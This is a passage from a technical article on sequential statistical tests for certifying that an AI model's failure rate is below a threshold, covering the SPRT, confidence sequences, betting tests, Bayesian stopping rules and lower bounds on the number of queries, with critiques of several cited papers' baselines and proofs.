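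The theorem concerns only the average number of queries, so another test may need fewer in the worst case. It shows that the SPRT is best only among tests whose error rates are no higher than the SPRT's actual rates. In the example, Wald's approximate boundaries give actual rates of 5.1% and 2.9%, so a test that used the full 5% for refusals could need fewer queries on average. The theorem also doesn't cover methods that collect different data, for instance by choosing which prompts to send, and these can need fewer queries. Finally, it covers only models whose failure rate is exactly p0 or p1, which real models almost never have.

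### Failure rates between the two stated ones

The SPRT is slowest when the evidence favors neither hypothesis on average. This happens in the example when the model fails about 0.5% of the time, because S then tends neither to rise nor to fall. The average run takes about 800 queries, a third of runs take more than the fixed plan's 915, and about 5% take more than 2,000.

The University of York's *Characteristic Qualities of Sequential Tests of the Binomial Distribution* tabulates a harder case, with stated rates of 0.5% and 1%, a 10% limit on false certification and a 5% limit on wrongful refusal. The test takes an average of 1,289 queries at the lower rate, 1,222 at the higher rate and 1,863 at about 0.72%, where it is slowest. A fixed plan with the same error limits takes about 2,470 queries, so even at 0.72% the SPRT uses 25% fewer queries on average.

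Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* warns that the SPRT may take more observations on average than a fixed-sample plan when the true rate lies between the two stated rates. This can happen when the error limits are strict. Under the Brownian approximation, at a rate midway between the two, the SPRT takes on average 80% as many observations as the fixed plan if both error limits are 5%, 98% if they are 1%, and 125% if they are 0.1%.

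The test also has no maximum length. The MIT lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* prove that the chance of a run lasting beyond n observations shrinks exponentially with n, so every run ends eventually and the average length is finite. But this chance can shrink slowly. At a failure rate of 0.5%, after the first few hundred queries, about 72% of unfinished runs are still unfinished 200 queries later.

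The simplest response is *truncation*, which means setting a maximum number of queries and refusing the certificate if the test reaches it. Truncation can only reduce the number of certificates, so the guarantee on δ still holds. In the example, a cap of 1,000 queries lowers the power at 0.2% from 97% to 90% and the false-certification probability to 4.7%. A cap of 2,000 barely reduces the power. If the tester instead certifies models that are ahead at the cap, some borderline models get an extra chance to pass, so the tester has to recalculate the error rates.

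Kiefer and Weiss asked which test has the smallest average length at the failure rate where that average is greatest. Lorden's 2-SPRT, which Encyclopedia of Mathematics describes, comes close to solving this problem. The tester adds a third rate, p*, between p0 and p1, and runs two one-sided tests on the same answers until either one finishes. One test compares p* with p0 and certifies the model if p0 becomes implausible. The other compares p* with p1 and refuses certification if p1 becomes implausible.

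With p* = 0.005 and both boundaries at 20, no run in the example can last longer than 1,842 queries, because the two boundaries move closer together as failures accumulate, until they meet. The 2-SPRT thus prevents very long runs on borderline models, but it needs more queries for good models. A clean run takes 595 queries instead of 373.

In *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021) numerically compute the best such test for pass-or-fail data. They set a maximum number of observations and work backwards from it. For each possible count of failures, the program compares the loss from deciding now with the expected loss from taking one more observation. Lorden had proved that when the test is tuned for a rate strictly between the two stated ones, the optimal test has a maximum length, so the backward calculation has a starting point. In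 every case they tried, the program found a test whose average length was greatest at the rate they had optimised it for, which means it solves the original problem. They don't expect anyone to prove that this always works.

### Sending queries in batches

Testers can avoid waiting for each answer by sending prompts in batches and checking the likelihood ratio only when a batch ends. This is always valid with boundaries at 1/δ and β, because a ratio with at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 has at most a 5% chance of being at 20 or above when a batch ends. In the example, a clean run with batches of 50 takes eight rounds and 400 queries instead of 373.

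*Group-sequential* plans go further and set the rule for each batch to suit the schedule. The DoD Reliability Analysis Center's *Understanding Binomial Sequential Testing* (2005) describes a two-stage version for testing devices, in which the tester takes a second sample only if the first leaves doubt. For a 1% threshold at δ = 0.05, the tester could send 350 prompts, certify the model if none fails and refuse if two or more fail. If exactly one fails, the model must pass 164 more prompts without another failure. This plan certifies a model at the threshold with probability 4.98% and a model that fails 0.2% of the time with probability 75%. A fixed plan that allows one failure has nearly the same power but takes 473 queries. At a 0.2% failure rate, the two-stage plan averages 407 queries, and it never needs more than two rounds.

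*CONSOL* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) samples repeated answers to the same question from a language model and uses an SPRT to decide when one answer is clearly the most common. After each round, the program calculates the smallest number of further answers that could end the test, typically two or three, and requests them in parallel. This wastes no calls, because the test could not stop before all of those answers arrived.

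The same idea helps less with certificates. After a first failure early in the run, a second could end the test with a refusal, so the smallest useful batch is a single query. A tester who expects mostly good models can instead set the batch size by the distance to the upper boundary. In the example, the first batch would be 373 queries, and a model with one failure would get a second batch of about 200. This could waste a few hundred queries on a model that fails often.

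Lee and colleagues generated 64% to 89% fewer tokens than always drawing 40 answers would require, with similar accuracy. That is a good result for question answering, but it doesn't apply to certification. To stop sooner, they set β to nearly 1 − α, where α is their equivalent of δ. In Wald's formulas, this puts both boundaries close to a likelihood ratio of 1, where the test starts. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it also means a power of about 5%, which is no better than issuing verdicts at random.

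### PROVERO and its baseline

*Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020), the most prominent use of sequential testing to verify neural networks, reports far larger savings than any in Doerks and colleagues' table. Their tool, PROVERO, decides whether a property holds for less than a given share of inputs. They used it on image classifiers, where the property is that a random small change to a given image changes its classification. The user chooses a rate θ and a margin η. PROVERO must answer "yes" with probability at least 1 − δ if the true rate p is at most θ, and "no" with at least that probability if p is above θ + η. In the terms of a certificate, θ is the good rate p1 and θ + η is the threshold p0.

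PROVERO tries easy tests first, because distinguishing a rate of 0.1 from 0.5 takes far fewer samples than distinguishing 0.100 from 0.101. It begins with wide intervals on both sides of the threshold. On the left, it tests whether p is near 0 or at least θ. On the right, it tests whether p is near 1 or at most θ + η. If neither test is conclusive, the program halves both intervals and tries again with new samples. It reaches the final test between θ and θ + η, which needs the most samples, only if p is very close to the threshold.

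Baluta and colleagues keep the total error within δ by applying the union bound over all the tests that the program might run. The intervals halve every time, so the number of tests grows only with the logarithm of 1/η, and the correction requires few extra samples.

In experiments on 38 networks with δ = 0.01, PROVERO needed between 27 and 687 times fewer samples than the baseline, depending on the settings. The baseline estimates p to within η/2 and requires 12 ln(1/δ)/η² samples. This formula comes from a Chernoff bound in which the required sample size is proportional to p, but it sets p to 1, its largest possible value. For a property that holds for one input in 10,000, this makes the sample far larger than necessary. Hoeffding's inequality is also far too loose at low rates, but it would require only a sixth as many samples for a one-sided error bound.

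An exact binomial plan with a fixed sample size can meet the same guarantee, and it needs fewer samples than PROVERO:

| θ and η | Chernoff baseline | PROVERO, average | Exact fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.01 | 553,000 | about 20,500 | about 3,100 |
| 0.001 and 0.001 | 55 million | 650,000 to 750,000 | about 31,600 |
| 0.0001 and 0.001 | 55 million | about 80,400 | about 10,500 |

The savings therefore come from a weak baseline. Testing easy hypotheses first is sensible, but PROVERO uses Chernoff bounds in every test and discards its earlier samples before each new one. An SPRT reuses every sample. With the settings in the last row and errors of 1%, it would certify a property after about 4,600 samples if none violated it.

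Baluta and colleagues give an example with θ = 0.1, η = 0.001, δ = 0.01 and a true rate of 0.3. The baseline needs over 55 million samples, while PROVERO returns "no" after 4,246. A well-chosen betting test, a method closely related to the SPRT, needs only about 30 on average, because 0.3 is easy to tell from 0.1. PROVERO uses roughly 2,000 samples on the wrong side of the threshold, testing whether p is below 0.05, before it reaches the interval that settles the question.

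PROVERO did achieve its designers' main goal of giving sound answers for networks too large for white-box verifiers. It reached a verdict within the time limit for more than 95% of the test images, on networks with up to 50 million hidden units. A simple binomial plan could also have handled networks this large, since it too needs only the network's outputs.

### Certifying agents

*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) applies the SPRT to AI agents, where each observation is a whole working session. The paper compares a required reliability of 85% with a good reliability of 95%, at an error limit of 5%. The SPRT needs about 58 sessions on average, while the fixed-sample baseline based on Hoeffding's inequality needs 184. That would be 68% fewer sessions.

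The baseline of 184 sessions is again too large, because it is enough to estimate any reliability to within ten percentage points, and the test only has to decide between 85% and 95%. An exact binomial plan for that decision takes 93 sessions and allows up to eight failures, with both error probabilities below 5%. The SPRT needs about 38% fewer sessions than this plan, which is still a useful reduction if a session takes an hour.

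The paper's second comparison, about 300 sessions against 18,445, is weaker. The larger number is Hoeffding's requirement for an accuracy of one percentage point, but the paper doesn't state which two reliabilities the 300 refers to. Its formula for the SPRT gives 300 when the agent is flawless and the required reliability is 99%. The zero-failure plan needs 299 sessions for that agent, so the SPRT saves no sessions. The same formula gives about 7,500 sessions for distinguishing a reliability of 86% from one of 85%.

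The paper also warns against watching a dashboard and stopping when the number looks good, which does invalidate the SPRT if the number is the observed success rate. Watching does no harm if the dashboard shows the likelihood ratio and the team certifies only when the ratio reaches 1/δ, because the error bound covers the entire run, however long it lasts. The team can also drop the lower boundary and keep testing for as long as its budget allows. The more serious restriction is that the team has to fix p1 in advance, and a poor guess makes the test slow. If the true failure rate is 0.05% and the team has set p1 at 0.5%, a run with no failures takes 595 queries to certify the model, compared with little more than 300 for a better guess.

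## Confidence sequences and betting tests

The SPRT requires the tester to specify, before the first query, a failure rate that counts as good. Clopper-Pearson bounds don't require this, but each is valid only at a single sample size fixed in advance. If the tester recomputes the bound after every query and certifies the model as soon as the bound drops to the threshold, a bad model gets many chances to pass. The first version of the University of Illinois bias certificates used roughly this stopping rule.

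### How repeated looking raises the error

Suppose p0 is 1%, δ is 5%, and the model fails exactly 1% of the time. The bound first reaches 1% after 299 queries without a failure. If the model fails once in those 299 queries, the tester gets a second chance at 473 queries, then a third at 628 if there have been exactly two failures, and so on. Adding up the probabilities of all the routes to a certificate gives:

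| Queries so far | Failures allowed | Chance that the model has a certificate by now |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 10.7% |
| 913 | 4 | 11.8% |

By then the error is more than twice δ, and it keeps growing. The *law of the iterated logarithm* implies that the gap between the observed and true failure rates, measured in standard errors, eventually exceeds any fixed limit. A tester with an unlimited budget would therefore certify this model with probability 1.

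Howard, Ramdas and colleagues simulated the same effect in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), using 10,000 runs of 100,000 coin flips each. Their work was motivated by online experiments, in which companies show visitors two versions of a web page and watch the results come in. Analysts often use fixed-sample statistics in these experiments and stop when the difference looks convincing.

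### What a confidence sequence guarantees

A *confidence sequence* is a series of intervals, one after each query, that all contain the true value together with probability at least 1 − δ. A certificate needs only the upper ends, U_n. The difference from an ordinary confidence bound is then:

A confidence interval guarantees that p ≤ U_n with probability at least 1 − δ for each n separately, while a confidence sequence guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, p ≤ U_n for all n simultaneously.

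*Confidence Horizons* (2026) points out that a confidence sequence puts "for every n" inside the probability statement. At the 95% level, this means that at most 5% of runs ever miss the true value, at any sample size. An ordinary 95% confidence interval limits misses to 5% of runs only at each sample size separately. Different runs can miss at different sample sizes, so the share that miss at some point can be much larger.

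The tester can therefore stop for any reason: the bound is low enough, the money has run out, or a manager wants an answer. Howard and colleagues prove that the definition is equivalent to correct coverage at every possible stopping time, including one chosen after looking back over the whole run. A confidence sequence also lets the tester keep sampling after just missing the target. Voráček notes that a tester who just misses with a fixed-sample test of 100,000 samples has used up the whole error allowance and can't simply draw more.

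Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins introduced confidence sequences in 1967, and Robbins developed them further with several co-workers over the next few years. Howard and colleagues extended them to many kinds of data without assuming a particular distribution. They reported that their intervals were less than twice as wide as a standard fixed-sample interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. Halving an interval's width takes about four times as many samples, so matching the fixed-sample width could still require many more queries. For certificates at low failure rates, the extra width depends heavily on how the tester builds the sequence.

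### Looking only when the sample doubles

The simplest construction uses the union bound. The tester divides δ among the looks and, at each look, computes an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound with that look's share.

If the tester looks after every query, the shares have to shrink quickly for their sum to stay finite, and the bounds become loose. Voráček avoids this by looking only when the sample size is a power of two. At n = 2^k, the share is

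> δ_k = δ / (k(k + 1)).

These shares add up to δ, because 1/2 + 1/6 + 1/12 and so on add up to 1. After a million queries the tester has looked only about 20 times, and the latest share is still about δ/400. Between looks, the tester keeps using the lowest bound so far. That bound is always based on at least half of the data, so looking more often would help little. Voráček shows that no confidence sequence can shrink faster in the long run, up to a constant factor.

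For p0 = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the first possible certificate comes at 1,024 queries, because 512 clean queries aren't quite enough for the share of δ assigned to that look. Most of this delay is avoidable, because the early looks use more than 80% of δ at sample sizes too small to ever support a certificate. If the tester instead makes the first look at 368 queries, with half of δ, and doubles the sample size for each later look, a clean run gets its certificate at 368. The rule allows one failure at 736 queries and five at 1,472.

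### Betting against a failure rate

The second construction replaces the bounds with a game. To test whether the failure rate could be some value r, imagine a bettor who starts with one unit of money. Before each query, the bettor stakes a fraction q of it on "fail" and the rest on "pass". The payouts are fair if the true rate is r: a correct stake on "fail" returns 1/r times the stake, and a correct stake on "pass" returns 1/(1 − r) times. A failure therefore multiplies the bettor's wealth by q/r, and a pass multiplies it by (1 − q)/(1 − r). After n queries, the wealth is

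> W_n(r) = product over t = 1, …, n of (q_t / r) if query t fails, or (1 − q_t) / (1 − r) if it passes.

The fraction q_t may depend on all earlier results but not on the result of query t itself. If the true failure rate is r, the average multiplier is r × q_t/r + (1 − r) × (1 − q_t)/(1 − r) = 1, so no strategy can make or lose money on average. The bettor's wealth is therefore a *martingale*.

By *Ville's inequality*, which Jean Ville published in 1939, a bettor who starts a fair game with wealth 1 has at most a δ chance of ever reaching 1/δ. This is because the average wealth stays at 1 or below even if the bettor quits on reaching 1/δ. If the bettor reaches 1/δ with probability s, the average is at least s/δ, because wealth is never negative. So s can't exceed δ.

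A wealth of 20 is therefore good evidence against r at δ = 0.05, no matter how often the tester has checked. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting*, run one such game for every possible value of r at once. The confidence sequence consists of the values for which wealth has not yet reached 1/δ. It excludes the true value only if wealth in that value's game reaches 1/δ, which happens with probability at most δ.

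Playing all the games takes no more queries than playing one, since they all use the same results. The tester doesn't have to fix the threshold beforehand. After ruling out failure rates of 1% and above, the tester can continue sampling until 0.1% is ruled out too, with no correction for testing two thresholds. To certify a single threshold p0, the tester only needs to play the game at p0 and never stake more than p0 on "fail". If the model's true failure rate is above p0, this bettor loses money on average, so the chance of reaching 1/δ is even smaller.

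Waudby-Smith and Ramdas developed the method for any scores between 0 and 1, where it gave much narrower intervals than Hoeffding's inequality and the empirical Bernstein bound. They also adapted the payouts to sampling without replacement from a fixed list, so a tester can estimate a model's score on a complete benchmark without running all of it. Ramdas and co-workers also proved that a suitable betting game can match or improve on any other confidence sequence.

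### Choosing the bet

All these bets keep the false-certification probability below δ, but wealth grows much faster with some than with others. If the bettor knew the model's failure rate p, the best choice would be q = p, which maximises the average growth of log wealth (the *Kelly criterion*). With a constant q, the wealth is the likelihood ratio of the SPRT with p1 = q, so the tester must still guess p, but can now hedge across several values of q or adjust q as results arrive.

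A tester can hedge by dividing the initial stake among many bettors, each with a different q, and adding up their wealth. The combined game is still fair because it is a sum of fair games. This is the *method of mixtures*, which Robbins and his co-workers used to build confidence sequences. A natural version for certificates spreads the stake evenly over all values of q between 0 and p0.

Voráček learns q from the results instead. The obvious choice, the failure rate observed so far, would be ruinous. After a few passes it is zero, and the first failure would then wipe out everything. He uses the *Krichevsky-Trofimov* rule, which adds half a failure and half a pass to the counts:

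> q = (failures so far + 1/2) / (queries so far + 1).

The table shows how many queries each method needs to certify a 1% threshold at δ = 0.05, depending on how many failures occur.

| Method | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-sample plan for that number of failures | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| Bet on zero failures (q = 0) | 299 | never | never |
| Constant bet, q = 0.2% | 373 | 574 | 775 |
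| Constant bet, q = 0.5% | 595 | 734 | 872 |
| Stake spread evenly from 0 to 1% | 449 | 683 | 882 |
| Krichevsky-Trofimov bet | 680 | 998 | 1,242 |
| Doubling, first look at 368 | 368 | 736 | 1,472 |
| Doubling, first look at 2 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
| Hoeffding-based sequence | about 42,000 | about 42,000 | about 42,000 |

Betting the whole stake on zero failures is equivalent to the zero-failure plan. Spreading the stake takes 150 more queries when no failures occur, but the first failure adds 234 queries instead of ending the test.

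The even spread eventually certifies every model that fails less than 1% of the time, but a constant bet of 0.2% may not. With that constant bet, the logarithm of wealth falls on average if the model fails more than about 0.5% of the time. The bettor then loses nearly everything in the long run, so a model that fails 0.7% of the time may never get a certificate. The even spread typically takes about 2,600 queries to certify a model that fails 0.5% of the time, compared with about 1,900 if the bettor had known the rate. A fixed plan of about 1,940 queries would certify the same model 82% of the time, so a tester who knows roughly what failure rate to expect is still better off with a fixed plan.

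The Krichevsky-Trofimov bet does worse because it starts by staking half the money on "fail" and takes a while to lower that share as clean results come in. This disadvantage grows as the threshold falls. At a threshold of 0.1%, the bet needs about 8,060 clean queries, or 2.7 times the minimum of 2,995. The even spread needs about 4,510, and its ratio to the minimum is 1.5 at both thresholds. In return, the Krichevsky-Trofimov bet can also show that a model's failure rate is too high. A bettor who never stakes more than p0 on "fail" can't show that, although a tester can always refuse a certificate without proof.

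The last row is so much larger because Hoeffding's inequality is very loose at low failure rates. Howard and colleagues give a simple formula for a sequence that "stitches" together bounds of this type over successive stretches of the run. At a threshold of 1%, a one-sided version takes about 42,000 queries, 140 times the minimum, and at 0.1% it takes about 4.4 million. A few failures make almost no difference to a sample of that size. The stitched formula adds far more queries than sequential testing could save, and Howard and colleagues recommend it only when a tester needs something that fits on one line. Their paper contains tighter alternatives, including mixtures for pass-or-fail data.

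Capping the bet can also increase the number of queries needed. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* bets on the error rate among the answers given by a language model that can abstain. A perfect answer multiplies the wealth by 1 + κ × p0, where κ is at most 0.5. At p0 = 1%, the maximum κ amounts to betting that the model fails 0.5% of the time, and a run with no errors takes about 600 queries instead of 299.

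Even so, the capped bet did best in that paper's comparison. Out of 716 combinations of model, data set, confidence score and risk target, it certified 80 at strict targets, compared with 72 for the empirical Bernstein bound and 51 for Hoeffding's inequality. The paper applied the bet to data sets of fixed size, so the gains came from a tighter bound, not from stopping early. The paper also had no Clopper-Pearson baseline, which would have been the strongest competitor on its pass-or-fail tasks.

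### Experiments on image classifiers

The best measurements of what these methods save come from *randomized smoothing*, a way of making image classifiers robust. The classifier labels many copies of an image with random noise added, and the most common label becomes the output. If that label's share is large enough, a theorem guarantees that no change to the image below a certain size, called the radius, can alter the output. The share has to be estimated by sampling, usually by classifying 100,000 noisy copies of each image, with δ = 0.001.

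Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, had already reduced the number of samples with a staged test. In the version Voráček used for comparison, the tester tries to certify the image with 100 samples, then with 1,000, 10,000 and finally 120,000, and allows each stage a quarter of δ. Horváth and colleagues reported using up to 55 times fewer samples than if they had always drawn the full sample. Voráček tested whether confidence sequences improve on this, using images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. The table gives the average number of samples per image needed to determine whether the image was robust at the given radius.

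| Radius | Winner's share required | Staged test | Doubling | Betting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 69% | 1,976 | 635 | 531 |
| 1.25 | 89% | 3,593 | 2,557 | 2,169 |
| 2 | 98% | 4,623 | 2,670 | 2,130 |

The betting test needed 40% to 73% fewer samples than the staged test, and 46 to 188 times fewer than the usual 100,000. It beat the staged test partly because the stages are so far apart. At radius 2, even an image whose noisy copies all get the same answer needs about 300 samples, but the staged test has no stage between 100 and 1,000, so it has to take 1,000.

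In theory, the doubling method should need fewer samples than the Krichevsky-Trofimov bet when the target width is small enough, because its intervals shrink slightly faster. When Voráček ran both until the interval was narrower than a set width, doubling needed fewer samples only at the narrowest width, 0.01, where it took 197,628 samples and the Krichevsky-Trofimov bet took 199,771.

Both methods control the error, so the savings don't weaken the guarantee. But the savings don't carry over directly to language-model certificates with low thresholds. The required shares correspond to failure thresholds of 31%, 11% and 2%, and most images are far from the threshold, so a few hundred samples are enough to decide. At a threshold of 0.1%, a few hundred queries can't certify a model even with early stopping and even if none of them fails.

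### Certifying answers to a single prompt

*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) applies a confidence sequence while a language model is in use. The model answers a user's question repeatedly, and an automatic checker marks each answer as valid or invalid. If the sequence shows that the share of invalid answers is below a chosen limit, the system returns a newly generated answer to the user. If the share is above the limit, or still unclear after a maximum number of samples, the system declines to answer. The prompt distribution here is a single prompt, and all the randomness comes from sampling the model's output.

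In the experiments, Llama-3.3-70B answered factual questions with a limit of 40% invalid answers, δ = 0.05 and at most 40 samples. The system certified all the easy questions, after an average of 9.3 samples, and rejected all the hard ones, many of which had no knowable answer, after an average of 6.1. It certified half of the medium questions and rejected the other half.

This method aims to control error but has two problems, the first of which is in the proof. Mohandas uses a Hoeffding-based formula that assigns an error share of δ/(2(k + 1)) to sample size 2^k. Those shares shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so the union bound gives no guarantee. The flaw also makes the formula appear to need fewer samples than it should. For a threshold of 1%, it requires about 32,000 clean samples, compared with 42,000 for the valid formula from Howard and colleagues. With a limit of 40% and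 at most 40 samples, the flaw matters little in practice because the formula is very conservative at such small sizes.

Second, the reported sample counts don't fit the formula. With these settings, the formula can't certify a question before the 17th sample, even if every answer is valid, and can't reject one before the 7th. The reported averages of 9.3 and 6.1 are therefore impossible, so the experiments must have used a different rule or different settings. A correct rule could need fewer samples than either average for the easy questions, since six valid answers in a row are enough to rule out a rate of invalid answers of 40% or more.

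Even a flawless version would be practical only for loose limits on the rate of invalid answers. To keep that rate below 1%, the system would have to generate at least 299 answers for every one it gives to a user.

### Stopping when the estimate is precise enough

Some of the largest savings reported for language-model testing come from rules that stop once an estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) replayed the results of 206 models that accept images and text on about 14,400 benchmark questions. Stopping each evaluation once the 95% interval was within 2.5 points of the estimate on either side saved 80% of the cost. A margin of 2 points required around 30% of the questions, and a margin of 1.5 points required about half.

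Their method is Stuart Pocock's group-sequential test from clinical trials, not a confidence sequence. The tester checks the results after each batch and uses the same limit every time, which is stricter than the limit for a single test so that the total error stays at 5%. This controls the error only if the tester fixes the number of checks in advance and the scores roughly follow a bell curve. The second condition fails at low failure rates, where a run may have no failures and therefore an estimated variance of zero.

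Most of the 80% reduction in questions comes from accepting a wider interval. The width depends mainly on the number of questions, so a tester who wants a margin of 2.5 points could decide in advance to use about a fifth of the benchmark. Arviv and colleagues note that a fixed-sample method gives more precision per question than their sequential one.

Stopping early helps more when the goal is to make a decision about a model than when it is only to estimate its score. In one experiment, models were dropped as soon as they were clearly below 60 points, and the rest were measured to within 2 points. This took 30% of the questions, compared with 50% without the cut-off, and removed 86 models early. In a comparison of 1,000 pairs of leading models, the sequential test found a clear winner in 76% of pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 questions did so in 55%. This second result does not show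 a saving in questions, because the sequential test could use the whole benchmark on close pairs.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that uses a Bayesian rule to decide when to stop sampling. Bayesian inference starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over possible success rates, and updates it with the results to get a *posterior*. The tool stops when the central 97% of the posterior, the *credible interval*, is less than five percentage points wide. In nine settings, each with about 200 questions and ten attempts per question, it cut the number of attempts by 57% to 97% and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

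The baseline again explains part of this, because ten answers to the same question add much less information than answers to ten different questions. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the tool stopped after 318 of 2,000 attempts. Those 318 covered all 200 questions, so almost all the attempts it skipped were repeats.

Pilditch states that the rule targets an interval width and does not control an error rate. In simulations with fixed samples of 20 to 100 questions, nominal 94% intervals contained the true rate only about 80% of the time, so early stopping did not cause the shortfall. A likely reason is that the interval describes the average over the questions in the test, while the simulation compared it with the average over all the questions that could have been in the test, which is the average a certificate concerns.

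The tool is also unsuitable for low failure rates. It keeps every question's success probability between 0.25% and 99.75% to avoid numerical problems, so it can't represent a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts. In the simulations where the true rate was exactly 0% or 100%, the intervals never contained it. When the success rate is below 1%, the tool treats the interval as five times wider to guard against overlooking a dangerous ability that a model shows only occasionally. This safeguard doesn't help with a model that succeeds 99.9% of the time.

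### May a Bayesian ignore the stopping rule?

Pilditch defends stopping at will with the *Stopping Rule Principle*, which goes back to the statistician George Barnard in the 1940s. If a model fails once in 473 queries, the probability of those results at a failure rate p is p × (1 − p)^472, whether the tester planned 473 queries or decided to stop there during testing. The posterior depends only on this probability and the prior, so the tester's intentions don't affect it. On this view, correcting for repeated looks wrongly makes the evidence depend on those intentions.

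The principle is correct about the posterior, but following it doesn't keep the probability of false certification at or below δ. Suppose a tester starts by treating all failure rates p as equally likely, and certifies once the posterior probability that p is below 1% reaches 95%. This takes 298 queries with no failures and 472 with one failure, in each case one fewer than the Clopper-Pearson bound requires. The Bayesian tester therefore stops at almost the same points as the naive tester at the start of this section, and certifies a model with a failure rate of exactly 1% about 12% of the time within 1,000 queries.

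The two sides guarantee different things. If the failure rates of the tested models follow the prior, at most 5% of the Bayesian's certificates are wrong, under any stopping rule. This is an average over models, and in one respect it is more useful than δ, because it describes the certificates the tester actually issues. But it depends on the prior being accurate. If a developer keeps submitting models just above the threshold, far more than 5% of their certificates will be false, and the tester can't rule this out from the prior alone. The guarantee on δ holds for every model, including one chosen in the hope of getting a false certificate. Pilditch also acknowledges that the principle requires a fixed prior. The tool has one for a model's overall score, but for single questions it adjusts the prior to the data.

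A tester can keep the Bayesian calculation and still control δ by using a *Bayes factor* to decide when to stop. When the stake is spread evenly over rates from 0 to 1%, the bettor's wealth equals this factor, which is the probability of the results averaged over those rates, divided by their probability at exactly 1%. By Ville's inequality, a tester who waits for a Bayes factor of 20 issues a false certificate at most 5% of the time, however often they look. A clean run then stops after 449 queries instead of 298.

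## The number of queries that no valid method can avoid

At a threshold of 1% and δ = 0.05, every valid test described so far needs at least 299 queries to certify a model that never fails. A short proof shows that no valid method can use fewer unless the tester assumes something about the model.

### A model that fails equally often on every prompt

If a model fails with probability p0 on every prompt, the chance that the next answer passes is always 1 − p0, even if the tester chooses each prompt after studying all the earlier answers and can stop at any time. The chance of n passes in a row is therefore (1 − p0)^n.

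Now take any test that issues a certificate after n queries without a failure. This model gets the certificate with probability at least (1 − p0)^n. Strictly, a certificate is false only if the failure probability is above p0, but a model that exceeds p0 by a tiny amount passes almost as often. A valid test must therefore satisfy

> (1 − p0)^n ≤ δ,

which is the condition that defines the zero-failure plan. Early stopping can't reduce n, because a test that stopped any sooner would certify this model too often. Choosing prompts cleverly can't reduce it either, because this model has no weak spots to find.

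Some tests certify only a share c of clean runs, for instance by drawing a random number. The condition is then c × (1 − p0)^n ≤ δ. After 1,000 clean queries at a threshold of 0.1%, c can be at most 14%, and the randomized Clopper-Pearson bound achieves this maximum. If the length of a clean run varies by chance, the limit applies to its average length. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) proves this for AI agents attempting tasks with several steps. For a one-step task, the result is that a test certain to certify a flawless model makes at least ln δ / ln(1 − p0) queries on average, which is 298.1 in the example.

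The argument extends to models that always give the same answer to the same prompt, but it needs a different example, because such a model can't fail 1% of the time on every prompt. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) builds one with a hash function, a formula that turns each prompt into a random-looking number between 0 and 1. The model fails on exactly those prompts whose number is below ε. A tester who doesn't know the formula has a chance of ε of hitting a failure with each new prompt, however they pick it, so m queries find one with probability at most mε. If one prompt in 10,000 fails, 100 queries find no failures at least 99% of the time.

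These probabilities are averages over all the formulas the model might contain, so at least one formula must be at least as hard for the tester as the average. For n different prompts, the average chance of a clean run is again (1 − ε)^n. The minimum of 299 queries therefore also holds for deterministic models, as long as the number of possible prompts is very large.

### Sampling from altered outputs

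A tester with some control over the model could change how it generates text, for example by raising the sampling temperature so that unusual answers come up more often. The tester would then sample from this changed distribution, called the proposal distribution, and correct for the change afterwards. This alone does not avoid the limit.

Suppose the threshold is 1% and the model's possible answers, across all prompts, are divided into 100 groups, each with a 1% chance under normal sampling. This is approximately possible if no single answer has much probability. Under the proposal, the probabilities of the 100 groups still add up to 1, so at least one group has a probability of 1% or less. If that group contains all the failures, sampling from the proposal finds them no faster than normal sampling, and a clean run of n queries is at least as likely as before. Changing the proposal during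 the test doesn't help, because Srivastava's construction works for answers as well as prompts. If a hidden formula marks 1% of all possible answers as failures, each new answer has a 1% chance of being one, whichever distribution it came from.

The proposal can also do much worse than normal sampling, because it may almost never produce the answers in the unlucky group. *Entropy minimizing distributions are worst-case optimal importance proposals* (2022) studies which proposal is best when the target distribution is uncertain. According to the paper, the number of samples needed in the worst case is usually infinite, so it compares the logarithm of the number each proposal needs with the logarithm for a reference proposal.

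The grouping argument fails if one answer is very common. For example, if a model refuses 60% of prompts in exactly the same words, and the judge looks only at the answer, a single judgement covers all of those prompts.

### The average number of queries before a verdict

Most real models fail now and then, and for them the useful quantity is the average number of queries before a verdict. Suppose a model fails with probability p on every prompt, and a test is sure to reach the correct verdict on it eventually: a certificate if p is below p0, or a refusal if p is above it. A model exactly at the threshold may get that same verdict with probability at most δ. Then

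> average number of queries ≥ ln(1/δ) / KL(p, p0),

where KL is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which measures how much evidence against p0 one result from the model provides on average:

> KL(p, p0) = p × ln(p/p0) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − p0)).

Agrawal, Ram and Ramdas (2025), in *On Stopping Times of Power-one Sequential Tests*, prove this for independent data of any kind. For passes and failures, a proof needs only the log-likelihood ratio S from the SPRT, this time comparing p with p0:

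- When the test stops, the average of S is the average number of queries times KL(p, p0), by Wald's rule.
- Any sequence of results is e^(−S) times as probable at p0 as at p. The chance that a model at p0 gets the verdict is therefore at least the average of e^(−S) over runs of the model at p.
- Because the exponential curve bends upwards, the average of e^(−S) is at least e raised to minus the average of S. This can't exceed δ, and taking logarithms gives the bound.

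For a threshold of 1% and δ = 0.05, the bound gives:

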